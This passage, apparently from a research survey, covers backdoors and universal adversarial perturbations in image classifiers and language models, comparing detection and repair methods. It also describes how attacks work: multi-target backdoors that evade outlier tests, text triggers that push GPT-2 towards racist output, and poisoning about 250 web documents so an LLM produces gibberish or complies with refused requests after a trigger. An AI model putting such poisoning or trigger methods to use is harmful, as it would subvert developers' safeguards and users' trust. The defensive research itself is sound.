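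These results largely reconcile the other two. Manoj and Blum kept their trigger within the PGD budget used in training, so PGD could add it to clean digits and the network could learn to ignore it. Weng and colleagues used small patches, which a faint perturbation can't imitate. Both studies used digits and the same PGD budget, so neither the dataset nor the budget explains why their results differ.

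The budget alone can't be the whole explanation, though. In the journal version by Gao, Wu and colleagues, the blended trigger has a strength of 10%, so it can change a pixel by up to 25.5/255, yet training at 4/255 still stopped it. This may be because the training perturbation only needs to reproduce a reasonable part of the trigger. Roughly calculated, a perturbation of 4/255 can cancel at least 16% of this trigger's effect on every pixel, but less than 2% of a change from black to white.

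One remaining difference between the studies is that Manoj and Blum gave their poisoned digits false labels, which conflict with the labels on clean digits, while Weng and colleagues kept the labels correct. A direct test would keep the labels fixed and vary the brightness of one patch from well inside the budget to well outside it.

Because a developer doesn't know the trigger in advance, Gao, Wu and colleagues combined spatial and PGD perturbations. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also reduced average clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.9% of the time. The journal version adds that when the attacker poisons 5% or 10% of CIFAR-10, the combined method weakens BadNets but does not stop it.

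### What an attack on a backdoored network finds

A backdoored network is easier to repair if the developer has some clean pictures, because they don't contain the trigger and further training on them doesn't reinforce it. The developer still has to find something close enough to the trigger to remove its effect.

An ordinary adversarial attack may be enough to activate a backdoor without its trigger. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted sample-wise attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. On a benign network, the wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes, but a backdoored network put more than 40% of the attacked pictures in the backdoor's target class. The attacked pictures produced features in that network similar to those of pictures with the trigger. The tendency towards the target class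 appeared with several triggers and datasets, and researchers also use it to work out which class a backdoor targets.

Niu and colleagues support this with a theorem for linear classifiers. Let P be the trigger, ℓ the number of poisoned pictures, K the number of classes and τ the margin on clean pictures. Under certain conditions on τ and the budget, the share of the adversarial perturbation's length that lies along P is at least

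a / √(a² + b²), where a = (√2 − 1) ℓ|P|² and b = ℓ|P|² + √2 K / (e^τ + K)

Their conclusion that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger overstates the result. The bound never exceeds 0.38, however large ℓ|P|² becomes, so the angle between the two could be more than 67 degrees. Even at that angle, they would be far more aligned than two unrelated patterns with thousands of pixel values normally are.

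The simplest repair based on this similarity is to train the backdoored network on adversarial examples computed for it, with their correct labels. Because these examples resemble pictures with the trigger, the network learns that the trigger doesn't determine the class. As the backdoor fades, the procedure becomes ordinary adversarial training, so it should protect against both attacks.

The full method, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), allows for some poisoned pictures in the repair data. It alternates between repairing the network and cleaning the data:

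1. Filter out the most suspicious pictures.
2. Train the network on adversarial examples, then on the unaltered pictures to recover clean accuracy.
3. Average the weights with those from earlier rounds to get a more stable network.
4. Compare the outputs of the original and repaired networks on each picture, and remove the pictures on which they disagree most.
5. Use the removed pictures to train the network out of its response to the trigger, and repeat.

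The cleaning matters because adversarial training on poisoned images can strengthen a backdoor, as Weng and colleagues found. Niu and colleagues report that PUD outperforms earlier repair methods and is competitive with leading defences against adversarial examples.

### I-BAU

The repairs by Niu and colleagues use a separate perturbation for each picture, although most triggers are shared. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, search for a single pattern v instead. Their method, I-BAU, starts from the backdoored network and n clean pictures and tries to solve

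min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(x_i + v, y_i; θ)

This is the objective for training against one shared perturbation, applied to a network that is already trained. The defender doesn't know the attacker's target class, so the search for v raises the loss for the correct label instead of pushing inputs toward a particular class.

The obvious approach is to compute a UAP with the 2016 algorithm, train on it and repeat. Zeng, Chen and colleagues tried this 20 times on a BadNets backdoor and found it very unstable. Part of the trouble is that the algorithm's pushes for different pictures can cancel one another. The other difficulty is that the worst pattern changes whenever the weights change. Writing H(v, θ) for the average loss, the full gradient with respect to the weights is

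∂H/∂θ + (dv/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂v

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. The second term accounts for how the pattern found by the search would change with the weights. This term is zero if the search reaches an exact maximum inside the budget, because ∂H/∂v is zero there, but in practice the search stops earlier. I-BAU approximates the second term and uses both to update the weights.

With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU reduced the success rates of seven backdoors from 98% or more to between 3.4% and 18.3%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. With only 100 clean images, it reduced one backdoor's success rate from 99.96% to 4.0%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. I-BAU took about seven seconds, compared with more than six minutes for a method that reconstructs a trigger for each class.

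I-BAU can handle patches partly because it limits the total length of v to C = 10, instead of limiting the change to each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has a length of at most √27, or about 5.2, which is within the limit.

### Shared Adversarial Unlearning

Training against every damaging perturbation does more than remove a backdoor, and it costs clean accuracy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, narrow the task by comparing the network under repair with the original backdoored one. A perturbation that fools the repaired network can relate to the original in three ways:

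- It sends both networks to the same wrong class.
- It fools the repaired network but not the original.
- It sends them to different wrong classes.

If a trigger works on a picture both before and after the repair, the original and repaired networks must both assign the triggered picture to the target class. Therefore, only perturbations that send both networks to the same wrong class matter for removing the backdoor. Suppose the trigger worked on all of 100 pictures before the repair. An attack can now fool the repaired network on 60 of them, but it can send both networks to the same wrong class on only ten. The trigger can then still work on at most those ten, provided it lies within the perturbation budget.

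Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) looks for a perturbation for each picture that raises the loss of both the original and the repaired network while keeping their outputs similar. It then trains the repaired network to avoid the original's wrong answer, though it may still give a different wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues compared SAU with I-BAU on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, using 5% of the clean training data for the repair. Input-aware triggers differ from picture to picture. The last column gives the share of pictures with the trigger that the model labelled correctly after SAU.

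| Dataset and trigger | Success before repair | After I-BAU | After SAU | Correct after SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 95.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 99.9% | 14.0% | 6.1% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 98.3% | 63.4% | 1.3% | 88.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 100% | 98.3% | 0.5% | 51.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, blended | 99.7% | 93.0% | 0.1% | 25.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, input-aware | 98.9% | 56.1% | 0.3% | 42.3% |

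I-BAU searches for one shared pattern, so its weak result against input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10 is expected. Its failure against an ordinary patch on Tiny ImageNet is more surprising. Wei and colleagues used recommended settings, which may not have suited the larger dataset, so the failure is stronger evidence about how well those settings carry over than about the objective itself.

A trigger can still cause errors after a repair has lowered its success rate. After SAU, the blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet almost never produced the target class. But the network correctly labelled only 25.3% of the pictures carrying the trigger, compared with 50.3% of clean pictures, so the trigger now acted as an untargeted perturbation.

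SAU worked against WaNet, a trigger that warps the picture, on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to their perturbation budget, which limited the search to changes of at most 51/255 per pixel value. The largest change to a pixel value in a WaNet picture averaged 44/255 on CIFAR-10 and 89/255 on Tiny ImageNet. But a white BadNets patch can also far exceed 51/255, and SAU removed it on both datasets. As with adversarial training on poisoned data, a trigger's size relative to the budget is only a rough guide to whether the defence will work.

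### Detecting both kinds of input

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and screen its inputs. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, looked for connections between adversarial and backdoor examples for this purpose. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, built UniGuard, a detector for both.

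UniGuard follows an input through the layers of the network. If the network classifies a picture of a truck as a bird, its internal representation of the picture must at some point change from truck-like to bird-like. The change can be sudden or gradual, and the defender can't predict the layer where it will happen, so checking a single layer may miss it. UniGuard compresses each layer's output to a few numbers, treats the results as a signal that changes over time, and summarises that signal with a network designed for sequences. A second model learns what these summaries look like for normal inputs and flags unusual ones, so it needs no examples of either attack.

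Fu and colleagues tested the detector on images, text and audio and report that it outperformed specialised detectors for each attack. Their test of NIC, an older method for detecting adversarial examples, is more relevant to the link between the two attacks. Earlier work had found that NIC also detected the TrojanNN backdoor, but the version that Fu and colleagues had to write themselves failed against other backdoors, even BadNets. They suggest that NIC detected TrojanNN because that attack computes its trigger from the network, which makes the trigger resemble a UAP. A detector that catches UAPs and optimised triggers may therefore still miss an arbitrary patch.

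## Finding which class a backdoor targets

The repairs described so far don't require knowing which class the attacker chose. A defender who can find that class learns that the network has a backdoor, and can then train away that one response instead of hardening the whole network. Most methods for finding the class rely on a shortcut that poisoning creates. If a network has a backdoor into "bird", it classifies any picture with the trigger as a bird, even a picture of a truck. A universal pattern that makes the network classify nearly every picture as a bird therefore need be no larger than the trigger. The pattern usually has to be much larger for a class without a backdoor, such as "frog".

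Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), built a detector on this idea. Let d(i) be the size of the smallest pattern that sends pictures of all other classes to class i, and let T be a trigger with target class t. The detector works if

d(t) ≤ |T| ≪ d(i) for every other class i

The first inequality must hold for any trigger that works, because the trigger is a pattern that makes the model classify other pictures as t. The second is an assumption, which fails if the attacker uses a large trigger or if some clean class has a natural backdoor.

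### Trigger inversion and the outlier test

Researchers call the search for such a pattern trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse uses the same formula for a patch as the search for natural backdoors, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ, with a mask m and a pattern δ. For a suspected target class t, it keeps the network's weights θ fixed and minimises

L(x′, t; θ) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean pictures x. The first term rewards patterns that produce class t, and the second keeps them small. The mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of these values, so an opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16. The search adjusts λ as it runs, to get the smallest pattern that still sends more than 99% of the pictures to t.

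The full test has four steps:

1. Run the search once for every class and record the size of each pattern.
2. Find the median size.
3. Find the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their median.
4. Divide each size's distance from the median by 1.4826 × MAD. Flag any class that scores above 2 and whose pattern is smaller than the median.

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution.

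Suppose the ten sizes are 20, 80, 85, 90, 92, 95, 100, 102, 105 and 110. The median is 93.5, and the median distance from it is 8.5. The smallest pattern is 73.5 below the median, so its score is 73.5 / (1.4826 × 8.5), or about 5.8. The next smallest scores 1.1. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the smallest pattern would score about 2.7, because the outlier lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

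A detector's detection rate is the share of backdoored networks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean networks it flags. A third measure is whether it correctly identifies the target class, since it can flag a backdoored network because of a class the backdoor doesn't target.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four with BadNets patches and two with TrojanNN triggers. All six scored above 3, and their clean versions scored below 2. The test flagged the backdoor's target class in every backdoored network. In four of them it flagged no other class, but it also flagged one clean class in a TrojanNN network and 23 in a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes.

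### What the search recovers

The reconstructed pattern often differs from the attacker's trigger. The table compares their sizes, measured by ‖m‖₁.

| Network | Attacker's trigger | Reconstructed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, BadNets | 16 | 12.0 |
| German road signs, BadNets | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces, BadNets | 576 | 171 |
| VGG faces, TrojanNN square | 3,481 | 311 |
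| VGG faces, TrojanNN watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

For the BadNets networks, the search found a patch similar to the original trigger and in the same place, but for the TrojanNN networks it found a much smaller pattern in a different place. Wang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to TrojanNN's method of tying the backdoor to particular neurons, which many other patterns can also activate. All the reconstructed patterns worked more than 97.5% of the time.

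The patterns were also close enough to the triggers to help repair the networks. Wang and colleagues added each pattern to a fifth of a sample of clean pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on the sample once. The success rate of the attacker's own trigger fell to at most 6.7% in all six networks. The same training without the pattern left the four BadNets backdoors working more than 93% of the time.

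Larger triggers are harder to find because their reconstructed patterns no longer stand out from those for clean classes. On road signs, detection failed once the white square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit depends on the size of the patterns for clean classes, and was 18% of the picture for digits and 39% for the YouTube faces.

Running one search per class is also slow. Searching all the classes took 5.2 hours for the YouTube network on one graphics card, and Wang and colleagues estimate up to 17 days for the TrojanNN networks. They found that the class ranking settles after about ten steps, so they stopped all the searches early, then finished only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and, for comparison, 100 random ones. This took 1.3 hours on the YouTube network and still found the target.

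### Starting from a UAP

Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) note in *Universal Soldier* that a search starting from a random pattern may find a feature of the target class, such as the wings of an aeroplane, instead of the trigger. They also found that Neural Cleanse mostly adjusts the mask and barely changes the random pattern beneath it.

Their method first computes a targeted UAP for each class, using the 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with one change: every small push must move the picture into the chosen class, not just out of its own. In a backdoored network, these pushes should tend to follow the shortcut. The method then splits the UAP into a mask and a pattern and spends up to 500 steps minimising

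L(x′, t; θ) − SSIM(x, x′) + ‖m‖₁

where SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two pictures look. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small result points to the target class. In one network with a backdoor into class 0, the final size was 4.5 for that class and averaged 53.8 for the others.

Xu and colleagues ran their main trials on 240 networks. The table compares their method with Neural Cleanse and TABOR, a later method of the same type.

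| Networks | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by TABOR | Flagged by Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a BadNets patch, CIFAR-10 | 93 | 92 | 98 |
| 45 with a backdoor, ten ImageNet classes | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| 15 with Latent Backdoor, a stronger patch attack | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| 15 with input-aware triggers | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 65 clean networks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Universal Soldier detected the backdoor in 171 of 175 networks (97.7%), compared with 84.6% for Neural Cleanse. It named only the right class in 165 of those 171 networks, and the right class along with others in the remaining six. The paper's conclusion gives 157 out of 160 detections, which doesn't match its tables.

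Most of the lead over Neural Cleanse comes from the 15 networks with input-aware triggers. This is surprising, because those triggers differ from picture to picture by design. The networks must also have responded to some shared pattern, even though the attacker never used one.

The method did worse on German road signs, which have 43 classes. It flagged 25 of 30 backdoored networks, while Neural Cleanse flagged all 30, and each wrongly flagged 3 of 15 clean networks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to using only 300 pictures, fewer than ten per class, whereas they gave Neural Cleanse the whole training set.

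On ImageNet, the second stage took about 4.5 minutes per class, compared with 18 to 25 minutes for Neural Cleanse. The 4.5 minutes excludes the time to compute the UAP, which Xu and colleagues say a defender can reuse on similar networks. But a UAP computed on another network can't have been shaped by this network's backdoor, so reusing it would remove much of the reason for starting the second stage from a UAP.

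### Triggers that are not patches

A colour filter or a slight warp changes the whole picture, and no small patch reproduces it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, search for the trigger in a transformed version of the picture. They convert the picture with a function φ, apply the mask and pattern there, and convert it back:

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) · φ(x) + m · δ )

If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. The right φ isn't known in advance, so UNICORN trains two small networks to approximate φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for the mask and pattern.

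With so much freedom, the search could find a transformation that produces class t without using the backdoor. UNICORN therefore limits the mask to 10% of the transformed picture and requires the altered picture to look similar to the original. It also takes the small part of the network's internal activity that the pattern seems to control, combines it with the rest of the activity from a different picture, and requires the network to still output t. A backdoor should pass this test because it overrides whatever else the picture contains. Without this test, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers on one network design fell from 94.3% to 64.6%.

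UNICORN flags a network if a reconstructed trigger for any class succeeds more than 90% of the time. The table shows how many of the 20 networks in each group it flagged, all trained on CIFAR-10. K-Arm, another successor to Neural Cleanse, saves time by scheduling the searches for different classes.

| Detector | Patch | Colour filter | Warping | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
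| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

The extra freedom made no difference for patches but a large one for the other triggers, and the method took 2.7 times as long to run as Neural Cleanse. A filter that passes the 90% threshold doesn't by itself prove tampering, because Tao and colleagues found colour filters that worked up to 94.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 networks nobody had poisoned.

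### Adding a UAP to a suspect input

A UAP can also reveal the target class while the network is in use. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, compute an untargeted UAP on the suspect network from 300 clean pictures and add it to each incoming picture. This usually changes the label the network gives a clean picture, but a picture with the trigger tends to keep its label, which is the target class, because the trigger outweighs everything else in the picture.

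| Dataset | Pictures with trigger detected | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.6% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| German road signs | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Sample-wise perturbations did worse than UAPs. Those computed with PGD detected as few as 91.5% of the pictures with a trigger and wrongly flagged up to 32.2% of clean ones. An attack computed on a picture with the trigger is optimized to change the label "bird", which is easiest to do by disrupting the trigger. A UAP computed on clean pictures mostly leaves the trigger intact.

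The method flags a clean picture whenever the UAP fails to change its label, so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the UAP's fooling rate. The method therefore depends on the network being easy to fool. On a network that had undergone universal adversarial training, most clean pictures would keep their labels and be flagged.

Even a false-alarm rate of 10% is high if triggers are rare. If one CIFAR-10 picture in 1,000 carries the trigger, then out of 100,000 pictures the method would flag nearly all of the 100 with a trigger and about 10,000 without one, so only about 1% of the flags would be correct. Xue and colleagues treat the network as backdoored if a picture keeps its label, but with these numbers one such picture is very weak evidence.

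The clean pictures that keep their labels may also come mostly from one class. If the UAP pushes most pictures into a single class, pictures already in that class will keep their labels. This would produce about 10% false alarms with ten equally common classes and about 2% with 43, close to the figures in the table. The most common class among the flagged pictures could then be the one the UAP pushes pictures into, rather than the attacker's target.

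*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha et al., 2020) also uses universal patterns as probes, but feeds the patterns themselves to the network to reveal whether it has a backdoor. The defender trains such a detector on many example networks, with and without backdoors, and so has to guess in advance what the attack will look like.

### Comparing certificates class by class

A defender may have a suspect training set but no pictures known to be clean. Zeng and colleagues propose a test for this case, based on the certified robust rate (CRR):

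1. Train ten networks on the suspect data with PGD adversarial training at 16/255, each with a different random seed.
2. Feed 100 inputs of random noise into each network.
3. Compute the CRR for each class and average it over the ten networks.
4. Look for a class whose CRR is much higher than the others.

Random noise has no correct class, so the CRR can't measure accuracy here. Presumably, the test treats all the noise inputs as members of one class at a time and certifies how many of them the network will assign to that class under the worst shared pattern. If the network assigns 70 of 100 noise inputs to "bird", and the certificate shows that no shared pattern within the budget can move more than ten of them to other classes, the CRR for "bird" is 60%. The other nine classes share the remaining 30 inputs, so their CRRs can't add up to more than 30%.

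Zeng and colleagues tried the test on CIFAR-10 with BadNets patches and two less visible triggers. In each case the target class stood out with a high CRR, which rose with the share of poisoned data. They attribute this to adversarial training, which Weng and colleagues found can strengthen a backdoor.

A backdoor's target class has a small pattern in Neural Cleanse but a high value in the certificate, because the two tests measure opposite movements. Neural Cleanse measures how large a change is needed to push ordinary pictures into a class, and a backdoor makes that change small for the target class. The certificate measures how firmly inputs with no content, such as noise, stay in a class. If the network favours the target class so strongly that it assigns noise to it, moving those inputs out of the class is also hard.

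In the earlier experiment with a faint trigger on digits, poisoning lowered the CRR. The inputs were real digits with true labels, most of them outside the target class, and the trigger could make the model misclassify them. A backdoor can therefore raise or lower the CRR, depending on which inputs and labels the defender uses.

The explanation also depends on adversarial training strengthening the backdoor, which it doesn't always do. In tests by Gao, Wu and colleagues, PGD training at the same budget almost eliminated a clean-label BadNets backdoor. If the ten networks never learn the backdoor, their CRRs can't reveal its target.

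The test needs the training data, so someone who has only downloaded a network can't use it. It is also slow, because PGD training with seven steps takes about eight times as long as normal training. Training ten networks this way takes about as long as training 80 normally, and computing any certificates takes more time.

The evidence is more limited than for trigger inversion. Zeng and colleagues call the identification reliable but give no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate. The target was class 0 in every experiment. A network might assign noise to class 0 for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, although a fixed bias towards that class wouldn't explain why the CRR rose with the amount of poison. Repeating the experiment with each of the other nine classes as the target would settle this.

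### Backdoors with many target classes

Neural Cleanse and the class-wise CRR both look for one class that differs from the rest. An attacker can defeat that comparison by planting backdoors that target several classes. Suppose five of the ten classes in the earlier example are targets, and the pattern sizes are 20, 21, 22, 24, 25, 95, 100, 102, 105 and 110. The median is now 60 and the MAD is 39.5, so the smallest pattern scores 0.7 and the outlier test flags none of the five small patterns.

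The test would still work on these numbers with four targets, but it can be less reliable on real networks. Wang and colleagues found that detection on road signs became very difficult with more than eight of the 43 classes infected. But the searches still worked, and every infected class had a smaller pattern than every clean one. Training the network to ignore the patterns for all classes reduced average attack success to 2.8%, even when every class was infected.

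Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, made every class a target at very little cost. "Universal" here means that the attacker can reach any class, using a different trigger for each one. Planting 1,000 unrelated backdoors in an ImageNet network would normally take a lot of poisoned data, so the attack builds related triggers for related classes:

1. Run sample pictures through a public network and reduce its internal description of each picture to 30 numbers.
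2. Average these numbers for each class.
3. Give each class a code of 30 bits. A bit is 1 if the class is above the overall average on that number, and 0 otherwise.
4. Draw the code as a grid of black and white squares, add it to a few pictures, and relabel them as that class.

Similar classes have similar codes, so a poisoned picture for one class also helps the network learn the triggers for others. With 2,000 poisoned pictures (two per class, or 0.16% of the data), the average success rate over all 1,000 classes was 80.1%, compared with 0.1% for random grids with the same number of poisoned pictures. In another experiment, 100 classes had only one poisoned picture each. Success on those classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70% as Schneider and colleagues added poisoned pictures to the other 900.

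Neural Cleanse did little to repair the model. It lowered the attack's success rate from 80.1% to 70.1% with 2,000 poisoned pictures, and by less than half a point with 5,000 or 8,000. Schneider and colleagues point out that an outlier test is poorly suited to this attack because every class has its own trigger. They also stopped any repair that lowered clean accuracy by more than two points, so a defender willing to lose more accuracy might have done better.

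### UMD: finding pairs of classes

An attacker can also use one trigger with several targets, for example to make a network classify cats as dogs and trucks as ships. A search for one small pattern that makes the network classify every image as "dog" is likely to miss this backdoor, because the trigger has that effect only on cats. Searching each pair of classes separately can find the backdoor, but it can also wrongly flag a clean network. Even a clean network often has some pair, such as cat and dog, where a small pattern is enough to change one class to the other.

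Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, tell the two cases apart by trying each pattern on other pairs. If a pattern found for cat → dog also turns most trucks into ships, the two pairs probably share a planted trigger. An accidental pattern that makes cats look like dogs has no reason to do this. For a pattern v found for one pair, its transferability to another pair (s, t) is

P[ k(x + v) = t ], for pictures x from class s

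UMD searches for a pattern for every ordered pair of classes, 90 pairs with ten classes, and measures how well each pattern transfers to the other pairs. It then builds a group of pairs whose patterns work well on one another but poorly on pairs outside the group. Finally, it checks whether the typical pattern in the group is unusually small compared with those outside it. It calculates the median and the MAD from the outside pairs only, so the suspected backdoors can't distort the scale as they do in Neural Cleanse.

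The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 networks that each method flagged. Each attack row covers 20 networks, half with a patch and half with a pattern spread over the picture.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes to one target | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| Two pairs | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Five pairs | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Eight pairs | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| Every class to a different one | 30% | 45% | 95% |
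| Clean | 40% | About 5%, fixed in advance | 10% |

K-Arm was better than UMD when there was a single target and worse when there were many. Xiang and colleagues chose K-Arm's threshold using networks they knew to be clean or backdoored, an advantage UMD did not have. In the CIFAR-10 networks that UMD flagged, it correctly identified 88% to 100% of the backdoor pairs on average. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it identified 65% to 96%.

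UMD raised few false alarms mainly because it uses transferability. A version that used only the sizes of the patterns flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, while the full method flagged one. UMD would apply less directly to the attack of Schneider and colleagues, because its search for a group allows each source class only one target.

### False alarms

A fixed threshold produces more false alarms as the number of classes grows. If the sizes for clean classes followed a normal distribution, each class would have a 2.3% chance of being small enough to score above 2. Neural Cleanse would then wrongly flag about 21% of clean networks with ten classes and 63% of clean networks with 43. With 1,283 classes, it would flag about 29 by chance, close to the 23 flagged in the YouTube network.

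Xiang and colleagues therefore raise the threshold with the number N of clean sizes:

threshold = Φ⁻¹( (1 − β)^(1/N) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and β is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With β = 5%, the threshold is 2.6 for 10 sizes, 3.2 for 88 and 4.0 for 1,800.

This correction still assumes a normal distribution, which real sizes don't follow closely. The clean version of the YouTube network had no class above 2, although a normal distribution would have put about 29 there. Published results for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 also vary widely. With a single target class, the detection and false-alarm rates were 93% and 0% in the main trials of Xu and colleagues, 95% and 5% in the UNICORN paper, and 55% and 40% in the UMD paper. Half of the triggers in the UMD paper were not patches, which explains part of the difference in detection but not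 the difference in false alarms, because clean networks have no trigger.

The samples of clean networks are small, too. One false alarm in ten networks is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Universal Soldier raised no false alarms on 65 clean networks, which is better evidence, but its true rate could still be as high as 4.5%.

These rates matter because most downloaded networks are probably clean. Suppose one network in 100 has a backdoor. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a defender who scans 10,000 networks flags 90 with backdoors and 990 without, so only 8% of the alarms are correct. Even at a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, about four alarms in five would be false.

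How much a false alarm matters depends on what the defender does next. Wang and colleagues argue that false alarms are not a serious problem, because a flagged class is easier to attack than the others, and training the network to ignore the patterns for the wrongly flagged classes lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This reasoning helps a defender who wants to use the network anyway, but not one who has to decide whether a supplier tampered with it, because a natural backdoor can produce the same small pattern as a planted one.

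## Universal triggers and backdoors in language models

UAPs and backdoors both have counterparts for text, but the budget and the target need new definitions. A detector for image classifiers can search every class in turn because the list of classes is fixed, but a language model has no such list. It continues a text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, choosing each token from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands.

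### From pixels to tokens

An attacker inserts a phrase into a text, usually at the beginning or the end. Tokens can't change in small steps as pixel values can, so PGD doesn't apply directly.

Text also has no natural counterpart to the budget ε. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a change of 8/255, but inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case the model should change its answer. Researchers instead limit the number of inserted tokens, and some also want the phrase to read naturally. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can detect the ungrammatical phrases of earlier attacks, while *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to people.

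Neither limit guarantees that the correct answer stays the same. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards calling a text positive. The model isn't wrong to respond to it, so a search for backdoors has to exclude such words.

### Universal triggers found by search

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) adapted UAPs to text. The objective is the same as for a targeted UAP, but with the loss L([v; x], t; θ), where [v; x] is the text x with the phrase v in front. The search starts from a dummy phrase such as "the the the". It uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the average loss most, and repeats this on new batches of text.

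One model classified film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the words "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, although the search excluded words that express an opinion. Accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger, so trigger length works much like a limit on perturbation size.

Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does, adding "nobody" before the second sentence lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of a second model, which was not used to find the trigger, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. Some of these answers may not be real errors, because "nobody" can change what a sentence means. But "championship", which is not a negation, also lowered the first model's accuracy, to 0.8%. Wallace and colleagues link these triggers to biases in the training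 data, which makes them similar to the natural backdoors in image classifiers.

Wallace et al. also attacked GPT-2. They considered it impossible to force one exact output on every input, because a strong language model continues the user's text grammatically. They instead targeted a type of content, and found a phrase that made GPT-2 produce racist text even when the user's text was harmless. A backdoor attacker is less restricted, because poisoning can teach a model to give one fixed answer to any prompt.

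### How many documents plant a trigger

Language models train mostly on text from the web, where an attacker can publish pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

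Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

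The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The result fits the theory of Manoj and Blum, in which the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share. It also means that larger training sets don't protect larger models, at least up to 13 billion parameters.

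The runs with 100 documents are also a rough control. The trigger didn't produce gibberish in those models, so its effect in the others came from the additional poisoning rather than the phrase itself.

In further experiments, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the model still mostly ignored phrases that looked similar to the trigger. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant, where the backdoor made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

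### Searching for an unknown trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a defender can recover planted triggers even when given a lot of information about them. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. They gave entrants all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the triggers for the other 80.

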